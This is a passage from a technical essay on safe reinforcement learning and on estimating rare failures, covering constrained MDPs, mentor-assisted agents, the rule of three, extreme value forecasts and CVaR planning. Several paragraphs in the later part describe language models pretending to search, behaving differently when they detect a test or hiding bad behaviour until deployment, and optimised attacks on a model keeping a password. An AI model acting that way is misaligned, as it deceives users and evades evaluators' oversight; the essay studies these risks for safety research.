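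Suppose the running example has a budget of ξ = 0.0005, with p = 0.001 and a cost of 1 for each disaster. The best policy that meets the constraint picks fast at random in half of all episodes and careful in the rest, for an expected return of 0.9945. A learner could also choose this mix under a penalty of L = 9, because careful and fast then tie. If a good fast episode returned 2 instead of 1, the constraint would still allow fast only half the time, and the equivalent penalty would rise to about 1,008.

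Supporters of constraints like this because a tempting reward can't justify taking more risk. Supporters of pricing will see the delivery company's mistake again, because a disaster counts for 9 in one task and 1,008 in another.

### "Zero violation" can still mean disasters

A constraint on the final policy doesn't protect anyone while the agent is learning. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that starts from a known safe policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget. The algorithm overestimates every cost, to allow for uncertainty, and every reward, to encourage exploration. It uses the safe policy until it has enough data to confirm that there is room in the budget. From then on, it picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose overestimated cost fits the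 budget. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy used in every episode has an expected cost within the budget, and regret in reward grows only like √K over K episodes.

However, the guarantee covers only expected cost. With a budget of 0.001, a learner can use the fast policy in all 100,000 episodes and cause about 100 disasters without violating the constraint. Liaw and Plaut point out that a learner can explore aggressively with some known probability if it has a known safe policy with slack and there is a limit on how badly any one step can violate the constraint. In the running example, the learner could use the reckless policy in one randomly chosen episode in a thousand and the careful policy in the others, and stay within the same budget.

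A much smaller budget, such as the one in 10 million that keeps the lifetime risk to 1%, would fix this in principle. But even in a task with one state and one step, the formulas would then require the algorithm to run more than a quadrillion careful episodes before trying anything else. With a budget of exactly zero, the theorem doesn't apply, because it requires a policy that stays strictly below the budget, and no policy can go below zero.

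The same arithmetic applies to a method from Mestres and colleagues, which constrains the probability of a collision directly. It limits violations throughout training, up to an error that shrinks with the number of trial runs. Their formula requires at least 120,000 runs before each policy update for an error of 0.01, and more than a quadrillion for an error of one in 10 million. They used the method to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, though they acknowledge that the experiments don't meet all the assumptions of the theory.

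Many other guarantees let safe episodes compensate for unsafe ones. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) observe in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that this was true of every known regret bound for primal-dual algorithms, a leading family that adjusts the weight on the constraint as it learns. With a budget of 0.0005, a learner that alternates between fast and careful is over budget by 0.0005 in half the episodes and under budget by the same amount in the other half. Over 100,000 episodes, its total violation is zero, but it has about 50 disasters. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls this total "cancel" violation and contrasts it with "hard" violation, which adds up only the excesses and is 25 here. Müller and colleagues designed the first primal-dual algorithm with a proven sublinear bound that doesn't allow cancelling.

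Even the strictest of these results depends on helpful conditions. According to Plaut and colleagues, Liu and colleagues' algorithm relies on having a strictly safe policy from the start, periodic resets, and observations of the safety costs. An agent facing an irreversible catastrophe may have none of these.

### Why trial and error can't avoid traps

A trap is a state from which the agent can never get back to good returns. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. An agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a state where it earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles.

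As in the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the agent can only guess which environment it is in. Whatever it does, its regret grows in proportion to the length of the run in at least one of the possible environments.

Some definitions of regret hide this failure because they compare the learner in each episode with the best it could do from its current position. A learner that falls into a trap in the tenth of 100,000 episodes loses nearly all its reward, but these definitions count only the loss in the tenth. In every later episode all actions return 0, so the learner does as well as it can and adds no regret. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for low regret in this sense across a wide enough class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

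The missing knowledge must come from outside the agent's own experience. Kosoy lets the agent hand over a decision to a mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. The mentor must never take an action that lowers the best long-run value the agent can still reach, and it must take the best long-run action with at least some small probability.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the mentor would behave in it.

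1. It samples a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis for a while.
2. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis still on the list implies that the mentor would never take that action. If so, it lets the mentor act instead.
3. It updates its beliefs from what it sees, including the mentor's choice, and drops hypotheses that have become too unlikely.

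In the two-action example, suppose the agent samples the hypothesis that b is the trap, so it plans to take a. Under the other hypothesis, a is the trap and a mentor would never take it, so the agent delegates. The mentor takes a, which rules out the other hypothesis. After this one request for help, the agent can safely take a on its own.

If we ignore constants, an agent that plans over about 100,000 steps would delegate around 18 times and lose about 6% of the achievable reward. But the constants in the regret bound include the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With ten hypotheses, this multiplies the bound by about 32, so at this horizon it exceeds the total achievable reward and guarantees nothing.

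The method also doesn't forbid catastrophe absolutely, because it drops unlikely hypotheses so that the agent can take calculated risks. The probability threshold for dropping them shrinks only as the inverse fourth root of the planning horizon. At 100,000 steps, again without constants, the threshold is about 6%, which is a high probability to ignore if the hypothesis is that there is a trap.

Kosoy's condition on the mentor is strict if some policy is perfectly safe. When a disaster is permanent and the careful action never causes one, each use of the fast action lowers the long-run value, so the condition forbids the mentor from ever using it. But if the careful action also had a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster per step, every policy would end in disaster over an endless run. The best long-run value would then be zero and no action could lower it, so even a reckless mentor would meet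 the condition.

### Survival as the objective

Plaut and colleagues drop reward altogether. Their objective is the agent's chance of surviving the whole run, the product of its survival chances at each step. The mentor may be imperfect, so they measure regret against it:

regret = mentor's chance of surviving the run − agent's chance of surviving the run

They require this difference to approach zero as the run gets longer. The table shows why a low average risk isn't enough. T is the number of steps, and the risk per step approaches zero in all three rows.

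| Risk per step | Survival over 100,000 steps | Survival over 10 million steps |
|--|--|--|
| 1/√T | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1/T | 37% | 37% |
| 1/T^1.25 | 94.5% | 98.2% |

Ordinary sublinear regret permits the behaviour in the first row, but Plaut and colleagues want the behaviour in the last. The total can shrink as the run grows, even though each extra step can only add risk, because the agent knows the run's length in advance and is more careful on every step of a longer run.

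Access to a mentor isn't enough to prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions the agent asks grows more slowly than the length of the run, then in the worst case the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof represents situations as numbers between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk that peaks in the middle of the section. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in the next. Suppose there are 1,000 sections, 100,000 steps and 100 questions. The agent never asks about at least 900 of the sections, so it has to guess there and picks the risky action about half the time. If the risk can rise by at most 1 per unit of distance, the average risk of a wrong guess is only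 0.00025, but about 45,000 wrong guesses leave the agent with roughly a 1 in 75,000 chance of surviving.

### Asking only when the situation is unfamiliar

To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's behaviour comes from a known class of policies simple enough for an agent to learn if mistakes were harmless. It is sufficient that the class has a finite VC dimension, meaning a limit on how many situations it can label in every possible way, and that the situations aren't too concentrated in a few places. The construction above violates this condition because the number of independent sections keeps growing as the run gets longer.

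They also assume local generalisation, meaning that if the mentor chose an action in one situation, copying it in another adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two. For example, a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably calls for the same treatment as a 3 mm spot. The agent doesn't have to know L, but it has to measure how far its current situation is from earlier examples.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version of the algorithm. Suppose a delivery robot measures how crowded a street is, from 0 to 1, and chooses between two actions, fast and careful. Its mentor chooses fast up to a crowding of 0.6 and careful above it. The robot knows that there is a cut-off but not where it is. It keeps a weight for each possible cut-off and proposes an action by a weighted random vote. It then asks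 the mentor for help, unless the mentor has already answered with that action at a crowding within 0.1 of the current one.

| Crowding | Proposal | Nearest example of that action | What happens |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0.30 | Fast | None | Robot asks, mentor chooses fast |
| 0.35 | Fast | 0.05 away | Robot uses fast |
| 0.57 | Fast | 0.27 away | Robot asks, mentor chooses fast |
| 0.64 | Fast | 0.07 away | Robot uses fast, a mistake |
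| 0.90 | Careful | None | Robot asks, mentor chooses careful |

The distance rule limits the risk each mistake adds. If L is 0.02, the mistake at 0.64 adds a risk of at most 0.0014, because the situation is so close to one where fast was right. The robot also asks for help at random moments, whether or not the situation is familiar, and reduces the weight of every cut-off that would have given the wrong answer. These random questions limit how many mistakes it makes.

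For 100,000 steps, the recommended distance is about 0.003, and the robot asks for help at random on 5.6% of steps. If we ignore constants, the bounds then allow about 170 mistakes and 6,400 questions, and the mistakes together add about 1.1% to the chance of catastrophe. Over 10 million steps, the added risk falls to about 0.5%, and the share of steps with a question falls from 6.4% to 1.8%.

The earlier paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in a world with irreversible steps and no resets. The 2025 paper proves that it can. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and each face the consequences of their own actions, so falling into a trap lowers the agent's reward for the rest of the run.

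The proof needs no change to the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues treat any step towards states that the mentor would have been less likely to reach as a catastrophe. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, such a step loses at most T, even if it ruins the rest of the run. The expected loss is therefore at most about T times the total probability of such a step, plus the small direct loss from the mistakes. In the example, this is about 1,250 out of a possible 100,000. Because the total probability of such a step shrinks to zero, the loss per step does too.

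### What the mentor has to supply

These guarantees only make the agent nearly as safe as its mentor. A mentor with a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has a 63% chance of causing at least one in 100,000 steps, and an agent that copied it perfectly would have zero regret. Plaut and colleagues accept this and argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if nobody can provide one, it may be better to avoid the application.

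The agent also can't count on doing better than its mentor. If the mentor always takes the careful action, the agent learns to do the same, even on streets where the fast action is harmless. Kosoy's agent can surpass its mentor because the mentor needs to take the best action only occasionally, but this requires a finite list of states and hypotheses.

The number of questions is another obstacle. Over T steps, it grows like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. With one feature and 100,000 steps, the agent asks for help on 5.6% of steps, as above. With ten features, it asks on 59% of steps, and still on 39% in a run of a billion steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a lot of computation and a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has. They suggest that starting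 the agent with a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions considerably.

Sometimes no mentor is available. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to an existing policy whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes only gradually with distance from them. Their algorithm experiments only within a trusted region around the familiar situations and stops committing wherever the evidence shows harm. The trusted region is larger for longer runs. The algorithm achieves sublinear regret if situations come from a fixed distribution. But if every situation is far from familiar, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, and the agent should always abstain.

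### When caution prevents learning

Abstaining is safe, but it can prevent an agent from ever learning. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, considers a learner that must stay safe under every explanation it hasn't ruled out, when the only informative experiments are dangerous under one of those explanations.

In the main example, a controller runs a device that is either healthy or worn. In each round, the controller chooses a power level u between 0 and 1 and earns u. A worn device also uses up u² of a thermal reserve that never refills, while a healthy one uses none. A noisy sensor reveals more about wear at higher power.

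Suppose the reserve is 10, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the run lasts 100,000 rounds. A controller that knew the device was healthy would run at full power and earn 100,000, but one that stays within the worn device's reserve can earn at most 1,000. Before exceeding that reserve, the controller can collect at most 5 nats of evidence (a nat is a unit of information), however long it waits. It needs about 23 nats to keep the risk of wrongly exceeding the reserve at one in 10 billion, the level Saligrama's formula sets for this run length.

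By Saligrama's theorem, even the best safe controller can switch to high power in at most about a quarter of runs with a healthy device. In the others it earns no more than 1,000. With an allowed risk of 1%, about 4.6 nats would be enough, and the theorem would no longer rule out the switch. Here the strictness of the safety requirement itself stops the controller from learning that the device is healthy.

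The learner can recover if it has an informative experiment that is safe under every explanation and that it can repeat without limit. In a braking example, Saligrama shows that braking as hard as possible is safe and informative, and that a controller that uses this experiment keeps its regret to about √(T log T).

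## Whether the probability of a rare disaster can be estimated

Most designers have a fixed number of trial episodes from which to estimate how often a disaster will happen. A designer who assigns a penalty to catastrophe must compare that penalty with p, and one who uses CVaR must know what the worst episodes look like. Even a designer who forbids catastrophe outright must check that the finished system meets that constraint.

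### The rule of three

Suppose fast gets through n independent trial episodes without a disaster. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n, which is small if p is large. A statistician can therefore rule out every p that would make the record less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is about e^(−np), so np is about −ln 0.05, or 3.0. The 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

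Certifying that p is at most one in 10 million, which keeps the lifetime risk to 1%, therefore takes about 30 million clean episodes. That is 300 times as long as the 100,000-episode run, and the ratio is the same for a run of any length. A test only as long as the run proves very little, because after 100,000 clean episodes p could still be 3 in 100,000, which would make the chance of a disaster in the next 100,000 about 95%.

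A policy also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If p is one in 10 million, fast has a 5% chance of completing 30 million episodes without a disaster. If p is one in 100 million, the chance is 74%. If one disaster occurs during the test, the designer needs about 47 million episodes in total to establish the same bound.

The test is dangerous because a policy at the limit would cause an average of three disasters in 30 million episodes. Designers therefore run most such tests in simulators, so the bound applies to the simulator.

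### How few episodes a CVaR estimate uses

A CVaR estimate from n episodes uses only the worst nα of them. In a test of 100,000 episodes, that is 5,000 episodes at α = 5% but only one at α = 0.00001, the level used earlier to enforce the 1% lifetime budget.

If the test contains no disasters, every fast episode returned 1 and the estimated CVaR is a perfect 1 at every α. The rule of three shows how far off this could be. Since p could be as high as 3/n, and the CVaR of fast is 1 − p/α, the true value could be as low as

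1 − 3/(nα)

The possible error is 3 divided by the number of tail episodes, so the designer needs 300 tail episodes to show that CVaR is at least 0.99.

| Tail fraction α | Tail episodes in a test of 100,000 | Clean episodes needed to show a CVaR of 0.99 |
|--|--|--|
| 5% | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 300,000 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 30 million |

Measuring p takes even more episodes than bounding it. The relative error of an estimate based on d disasters is about 1/√d, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 disasters. If p is one in 10 million, observing that many takes about a billion episodes.

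### Extrapolating from near misses

Fast returns either 1 or 0, so a clean record doesn't show whether it nearly crashed. A designer can learn more from the same episodes by recording a danger score, such as how hard a delivery robot had to brake. The designer can then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, to estimate how often that score would reach the level of a crash.

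The peaks-over-threshold method has four steps.

1. Choose a high threshold that only a small share of test episodes exceed.
2. For each of those episodes, record the excess y, meaning how far the score went past the threshold.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses: P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).
4. Multiply the share of episodes above the threshold by the fitted chance of an excess large enough to be a crash.

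The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how fast the tail thins out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential tail. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ means the score has a maximum.

A theorem from the 1970s justifies this form. For nearly all the continuous distributions in textbooks, the excesses approach it as the threshold rises. But the theorem doesn't determine how high the threshold must be for a particular robot. Anyone who uses the fit to estimate the chance of a crash also assumes that the tail keeps the same form beyond the highest score in the test.

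A small error in ξ can greatly change the estimated probability of a crash. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 test episodes exceed the threshold, the scale is 1, and a crash means exceeding the threshold by 11.5.

| Shape ξ | Estimated p | Lifetime risk over 100,000 episodes |
|--|--|--|
| −0.06 | 3 in 100 billion | 0.0003% |
| 0 | 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| 0.06 | 1.6 in a million | 15% |

With 1,000 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.03, so the test can't rule out any of these rows. The estimate is still useful, because the rule of three alone would give an upper bound of 3 in 100,000, about twenty times the highest figure in the table. But this improvement comes entirely from the assumed form of the tail.

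### Forecasting the worst prompt

Language models are well suited to testing this method because researchers can run them hundreds of thousands of times and check the forecast. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues used a version of it to predict a model's worst response to a large set of prompts from its responses to a small one. They based each prompt's danger score on its elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. Even a tiny probability can be informative, so the test set doesn't have to contain any actual failures.

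The method converts each probability into a score, −log(−log(probability)), and assumes that the scores have an exponential tail. It then plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity, fits a straight line, and extends the line to higher scores.

For example, suppose the most dangerous prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10^(−6), and the most dangerous in a thousand has 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the trend follows a straight line, it shrinks by a third of its remaining size with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

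Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The prompts were machine-written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 prompts for each. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for another method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

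The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Such a forecast is useful for deciding which model to worry about, but a designer who must keep risk below a fixed limit would need a large safety margin.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that directly. A smaller experiment counted any response containing the key information. Its forecasts of whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where its average error in the worst-case probability was 0.05.

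*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the same method on real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic. The unwanted behaviour was starting a reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast of the worst of 2,050 prompts, based on a sample of 250, was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

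They trace such errors to three causes. Random noise in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. Curvature in the tail, which breaks the straight-line assumption, can make it too high or too low. A rare kind of input that happens to be missing from the test set makes it too low.

One experiment was designed around a kind of input that the test set would usually miss. A model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimised against it. A test set of 44 prompts contains 0.14 attacks on average, and a deployment of 891 prompts contains 2.9. The line fitted to the test set therefore usually describes the ordinary prompts, while the worst case comes from the attacks. Better curve fitting can't fix this, because the ordinary prompts may contain no information about the attacks.

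Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it until the simple forecast becomes accurate. The training cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets. However, the training needs large sets of prompts that include the rare kind, so somebody has to know that kind exists.

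### Making failures common and correcting for it

A designer who can produce failures on purpose may not need to extrapolate. Importance sampling changes the conditions so that disasters happen often, then gives each one less weight to compensate. Suppose the designer alters a simulator to raise the probability of disaster from one in 10 million to one in 10. Each simulated disaster then counts as one millionth of a disaster. A thousand altered episodes produce about 100 disasters and an estimate accurate to about 10%. Ordinary testing would need a billion episodes to be as accurate.

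The engineer has to know how to alter the simulator to cause disasters, and exactly how much more likely the alteration makes them. If the altered simulator never produces some kind of disaster, the estimate leaves that kind out.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up the first benchmark for this problem for language models. They fed random text to three very small models and asked how often a given token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's top choice to come next. The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these outputs even once.

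Two kinds of importance sampling did best, followed by a method that does not search for examples. This method splits the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It can then combine every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because the probability of an event can be easy to estimate even when searching for examples is hopeless. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. One can estimate the probability of a chosen code by treating the output as random, even though nobody can find an input that produces it.

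Their ranking relied on help that a developer wouldn't have. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero, which their scoring formula can't handle, so they first adjusted every method's estimates using known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same benchmark without that adjustment. They propose a scoring rule that gives a zero estimate a large but finite cost. If p is the true probability and e the estimate, the cost is

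p^(a−2) × ∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)^a dt, from t = p to t = e

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the forecast is zero. The factor in front makes the penalty for a tenfold error about the same whether the event's probability is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. The rule is "proper", meaning that a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting an honest estimate.

The user chooses the parameter a according to whether underestimates or overestimates are worse. At a = 1.5, the loss is about 3.0 whether an estimate is ten times too low or ten times too high. At a = 2, the loss is 6.7 for the low estimate and 1.4 for the high one.

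The choice of a changes which method scores best. Parulekar and Liu's method, a form of multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, a probability of one in 10 million can be split into seven steps of one in 10. At each step the algorithm keeps the samples closest to the target, makes varied copies of them, and measures how many get closer still. With a = 1.5, this method scored best on two of the models and tied on the third. With a = 2, the method that recombines activations scored better, because its estimates are usually too high.

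Overestimating the probability of a catastrophe is often better than underestimating it. But an estimator that is always too high could rule out every useful policy, and its bias grew as the events became rarer.

None of the methods was accurate enough to certify anything. For individual tokens, the errors had a spread of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the method and the model. Some of the splitting method's worst underestimates came from assuming the wrong tail for the model's activations, a weakness it shares with extreme value theory. Even the true values were known only approximately. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four examples, which gives a standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, to be combined with other safety analysis.

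Researchers have since applied these ideas to larger models and to behaviour that matters more than a single token. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweighting the answers. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

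In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting to estimate the chance that a model's response runs far too long. They tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to the models' internals, and made estimates with as few as 200 evaluations. They drew the prompts from an artificial distribution that they could describe mathematically, and the estimates varied substantially when they changed that distribution. They warn against treating the estimates as rates in actual use.

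### When conditions change

Some researchers are optimistic that people could check a tail guarantee. Jones and colleagues think their method could extend to deployments of billions of prompts, since that only requires extending the line on the graph slightly. Developers could also update the forecast while a system is in use and stop before the predicted risk gets too high. Angell and colleagues call catching rare failures daunting but feasible. Some engineers go further and train learners directly on an extreme-value estimate of CVaR.

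The objection to all these methods is that they estimate the probability of disaster under a particular distribution of situations, which may change. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new applications. Banks similarly found that risk models calibrated on calm years underestimated losses in a crisis.

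A change in conditions can be too small to notice and still make the estimate badly wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, for a large enough deployment, two distributions can be arbitrarily close by two standard measures of overall difference and still have an arbitrarily large gap between their tails. In the running example, a change that affects one episode in 100,000 would barely change the averages, but if every affected episode ends in disaster, the lifetime risk over 100,000 episodes is 63%.

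When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 harmful requests without trying to trick the model being tested, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer went from about one in a million to 19%. They accurately predicted the worst case among unseen paraphrases, but they had split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both the data used to make the prediction and the data used to test it.

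The best evidence from real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations from an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. They then compared these rates with the rates after release. Over three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

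The team fixed its predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, and the worst one was too low by a factor of 21. The team predicted that the model would use a browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. If the simulation had matched the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

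This is encouraging for the optimists, because the users and their conversations did change between releases. But overall, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, although they were usually better where a rate changed by half or more. The method also can't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues also say that if a new capability creates a new kind of failure, old conversations may never trigger it, even with better sampling.

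The probability of a disaster would be even harder to estimate for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Williams and colleagues found that a detector based on GPT-5.2 recognised at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations as tests, but flagged only about 5% of real conversations. It flagged simulated deployments about as rarely as real ones, so simulating deployment removes the most obvious clues that a model is being tested. Wu and Hilton consider the extreme case of a model that behaves well in training and checks for signs that it has been deployed. Tests of such a model would produce no near misses to extrapolate from.

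One suggestion is to test on a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every situation the model might meet. If no situation is more than M times as common in use as in the test, the probability of disaster in use is at most M times the probability in the test. CVaR limits its imaginary opponent in the same way, with 1/α in place of M. If M is 1,000, keeping the probability below one in 10 million in use requires keeping it below one in 10 billion in the test. By the rule of three, showing this would take 30 billion test episodes without a disaster. Methods that can estimate such small probabilities are therefore valuable even to someone who would accept a much higher risk in use. The designer still has to justify the value of M.

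### What would settle the disagreement

Neither side's best evidence covers the whole problem. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by up to three orders of magnitude but kept the conditions fixed. Williams and colleagues predicted misbehaviour in real deployments, but only fairly common kinds. A decisive experiment would test predictions of rare failures in a real deployment. Before a release, the developer would publish upper limits on the rates of many kinds of failure too rare to appear in testing. Outsiders would then count those failures over a deployment at least a thousand times larger than the testing, with new users and new tools.

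If the limits are meant to hold 95% of the time, about 10 in 200 should fail to hold. Twenty or more would be strong evidence that the method is overconfident. The list would have to include kinds of failure nobody had thought of when the developer made the forecast, perhaps through a single limit on "anything else this serious".

The results on toxic prompts show that a straight-line forecast from an ordinary test set can fail across a whole range of models. It is still unknown whether a developer can tell beforehand which forecasts will fail. Such an experiment could answer that for offensive replies or faked searches, which happen often enough to count and do limited harm. For a catastrophe that must not happen even once, the developer would have to assume that its tail behaves like those of the milder failures.

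## Whether algorithms reach the tail objectives they are given

A designer who chooses CVaR still needs an algorithm that can find a policy with a high CVaR, which has proved much harder than maximising an average. A popular planning method gives wrong answers, and the standard way of training a neural network on CVaR discards most of the episodes it collects.

### What a smaller tail costs during learning

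Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, score a learner by its CVaR regret. They replace the expected return in each gap with the CVaR of the return, then add up the gaps as before. For problems with A options and a single choice per episode, they prove that every algorithm has, on some problem, an expected CVaR regret of at least

√((A − 1)K/α) / (24e)

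where K is the number of episodes, α is a tail fraction below one half, and e is about 2.718. Compared with the usual √K, the extra factor is √(1/α). It is about 4.5 at α = 5% and 316 at α = 0.001%, the level that enforces a 1% lifetime risk over 100,000 episodes.

Detecting a difference of D in CVaR generally takes about 1/(αD²) tries, compared with 1/D² for the same difference in averages. To see where the extra factor of 1/α comes from, suppose one option ends in disaster in 5% of episodes and another in 4%. A disaster returns 0 and any other episode returns 1. At α = 5%, the first option has a CVaR of 0, because its worst 5% of episodes are all disasters. The second has a CVaR of 1 − 0.04/0.05, or 0.2. The learner has to detect this difference of 0.2 from disaster rates that differ by only one percentage point.

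The table applies the bound to two options over 100,000 episodes.

| Tail fraction α | Rate of growth, √(K/α) | Proven minimum regret |
|--|--|--|
| 5% | 1,414 | 22 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 1,533 |

With returns between 0 and 1, CVaR regret cannot exceed the number of episodes. A learner whose regret grew at the rate in the second row would therefore be doing as badly as possible throughout the run.

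Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm, Bernstein-UCB, whose regret matches the minimum apart from constants and logarithms. For tasks with many steps, their regret bound grows like 1/α. It improves to √(1/α) only if returns vary smoothly, a condition that a policy like fast fails because its returns are all 0 or 1.

They write that low CVaR regret guarantees safe exploration. This is too strong, because CVaR regret is a sum over episodes and so allows some bad ones, as ordinary regret does. At α = 5% and p = 0.001, careful has a CVaR of 0.99 and fast has 0.98. A learner that used fast in all 100,000 episodes would have about 100 disasters and a CVaR regret of 1,000, which is within a limit of 1,414. The same limit would also permit about 1,400 uses of reckless, over four times as many as an ordinary regret limit of √K would.

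Bernstein-UCB also causes more disasters during learning when a designer lowers α to get a safer final policy. It chooses the option whose CVaR could plausibly be highest, and the range of plausible values widens as the tail shrinks. Suppose its only options are careful and reckless, with δ = 0.05. By its formulas, it uses reckless about 56 times in 100,000 episodes when α is 100%, which is the plain average. It uses reckless about 1,000 times at α = 5% and about 4,400 times at α = 1%.

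### Why CVaR can't be planned one step at a time

If the designer already knows the chances of every outcome, the learner doesn't need to explore, but it still has to plan. The standard method is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the episode and picks the best action in each state. This works for the mean because the average return of an episode is a weighted average of the average returns in its branches, so raising the average in any branch raises the overall average.

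Under CVaR, the best action in one state can depend on how bad outcomes could have been in another. This is because whether an outcome is among the worst 5% depends on all the other possible outcomes, including those in branches the agent never reached. Planners can avoid this problem by using nested CVaR, but that is a different objective.

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a way to plan for the CVaR of the whole return, and many later algorithms adopted it. The method adds a running risk level to the state, based on the imaginary opponent who reweights outcomes. Suppose the agent first lands in state s with probability q(s), and the opponent changes this to w(s), which can be at most q(s)/α. Then

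CVaR(Z) at level α = min over w of the sum over s of w(s) × [CVaR of Z given s, at level αw(s)/q(s)]

When the opponent puts more weight on a state, a larger share of that state's outcomes belongs to the tail. The agent then continues from the next state with this share as its new risk level.

Hau and colleagues confirm that this formula gives the correct CVaR of a fixed policy, but they prove that it can fail when a planner uses it to choose a policy, no matter how finely the planner divides the risk levels.

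Their counterexample has two equally likely starting states and α = 50%. In the first, the agent chooses between a guaranteed 0 and a gamble that gives 100 with probability 60% and −50 with probability 40%. In the second, it always gets 10.

If the agent gambles, the possible returns over the whole task are −50 (20%), 10 (50%) and 100 (30%). The worst half consists of all the −50s and three fifths of the 10s, so the CVaR is

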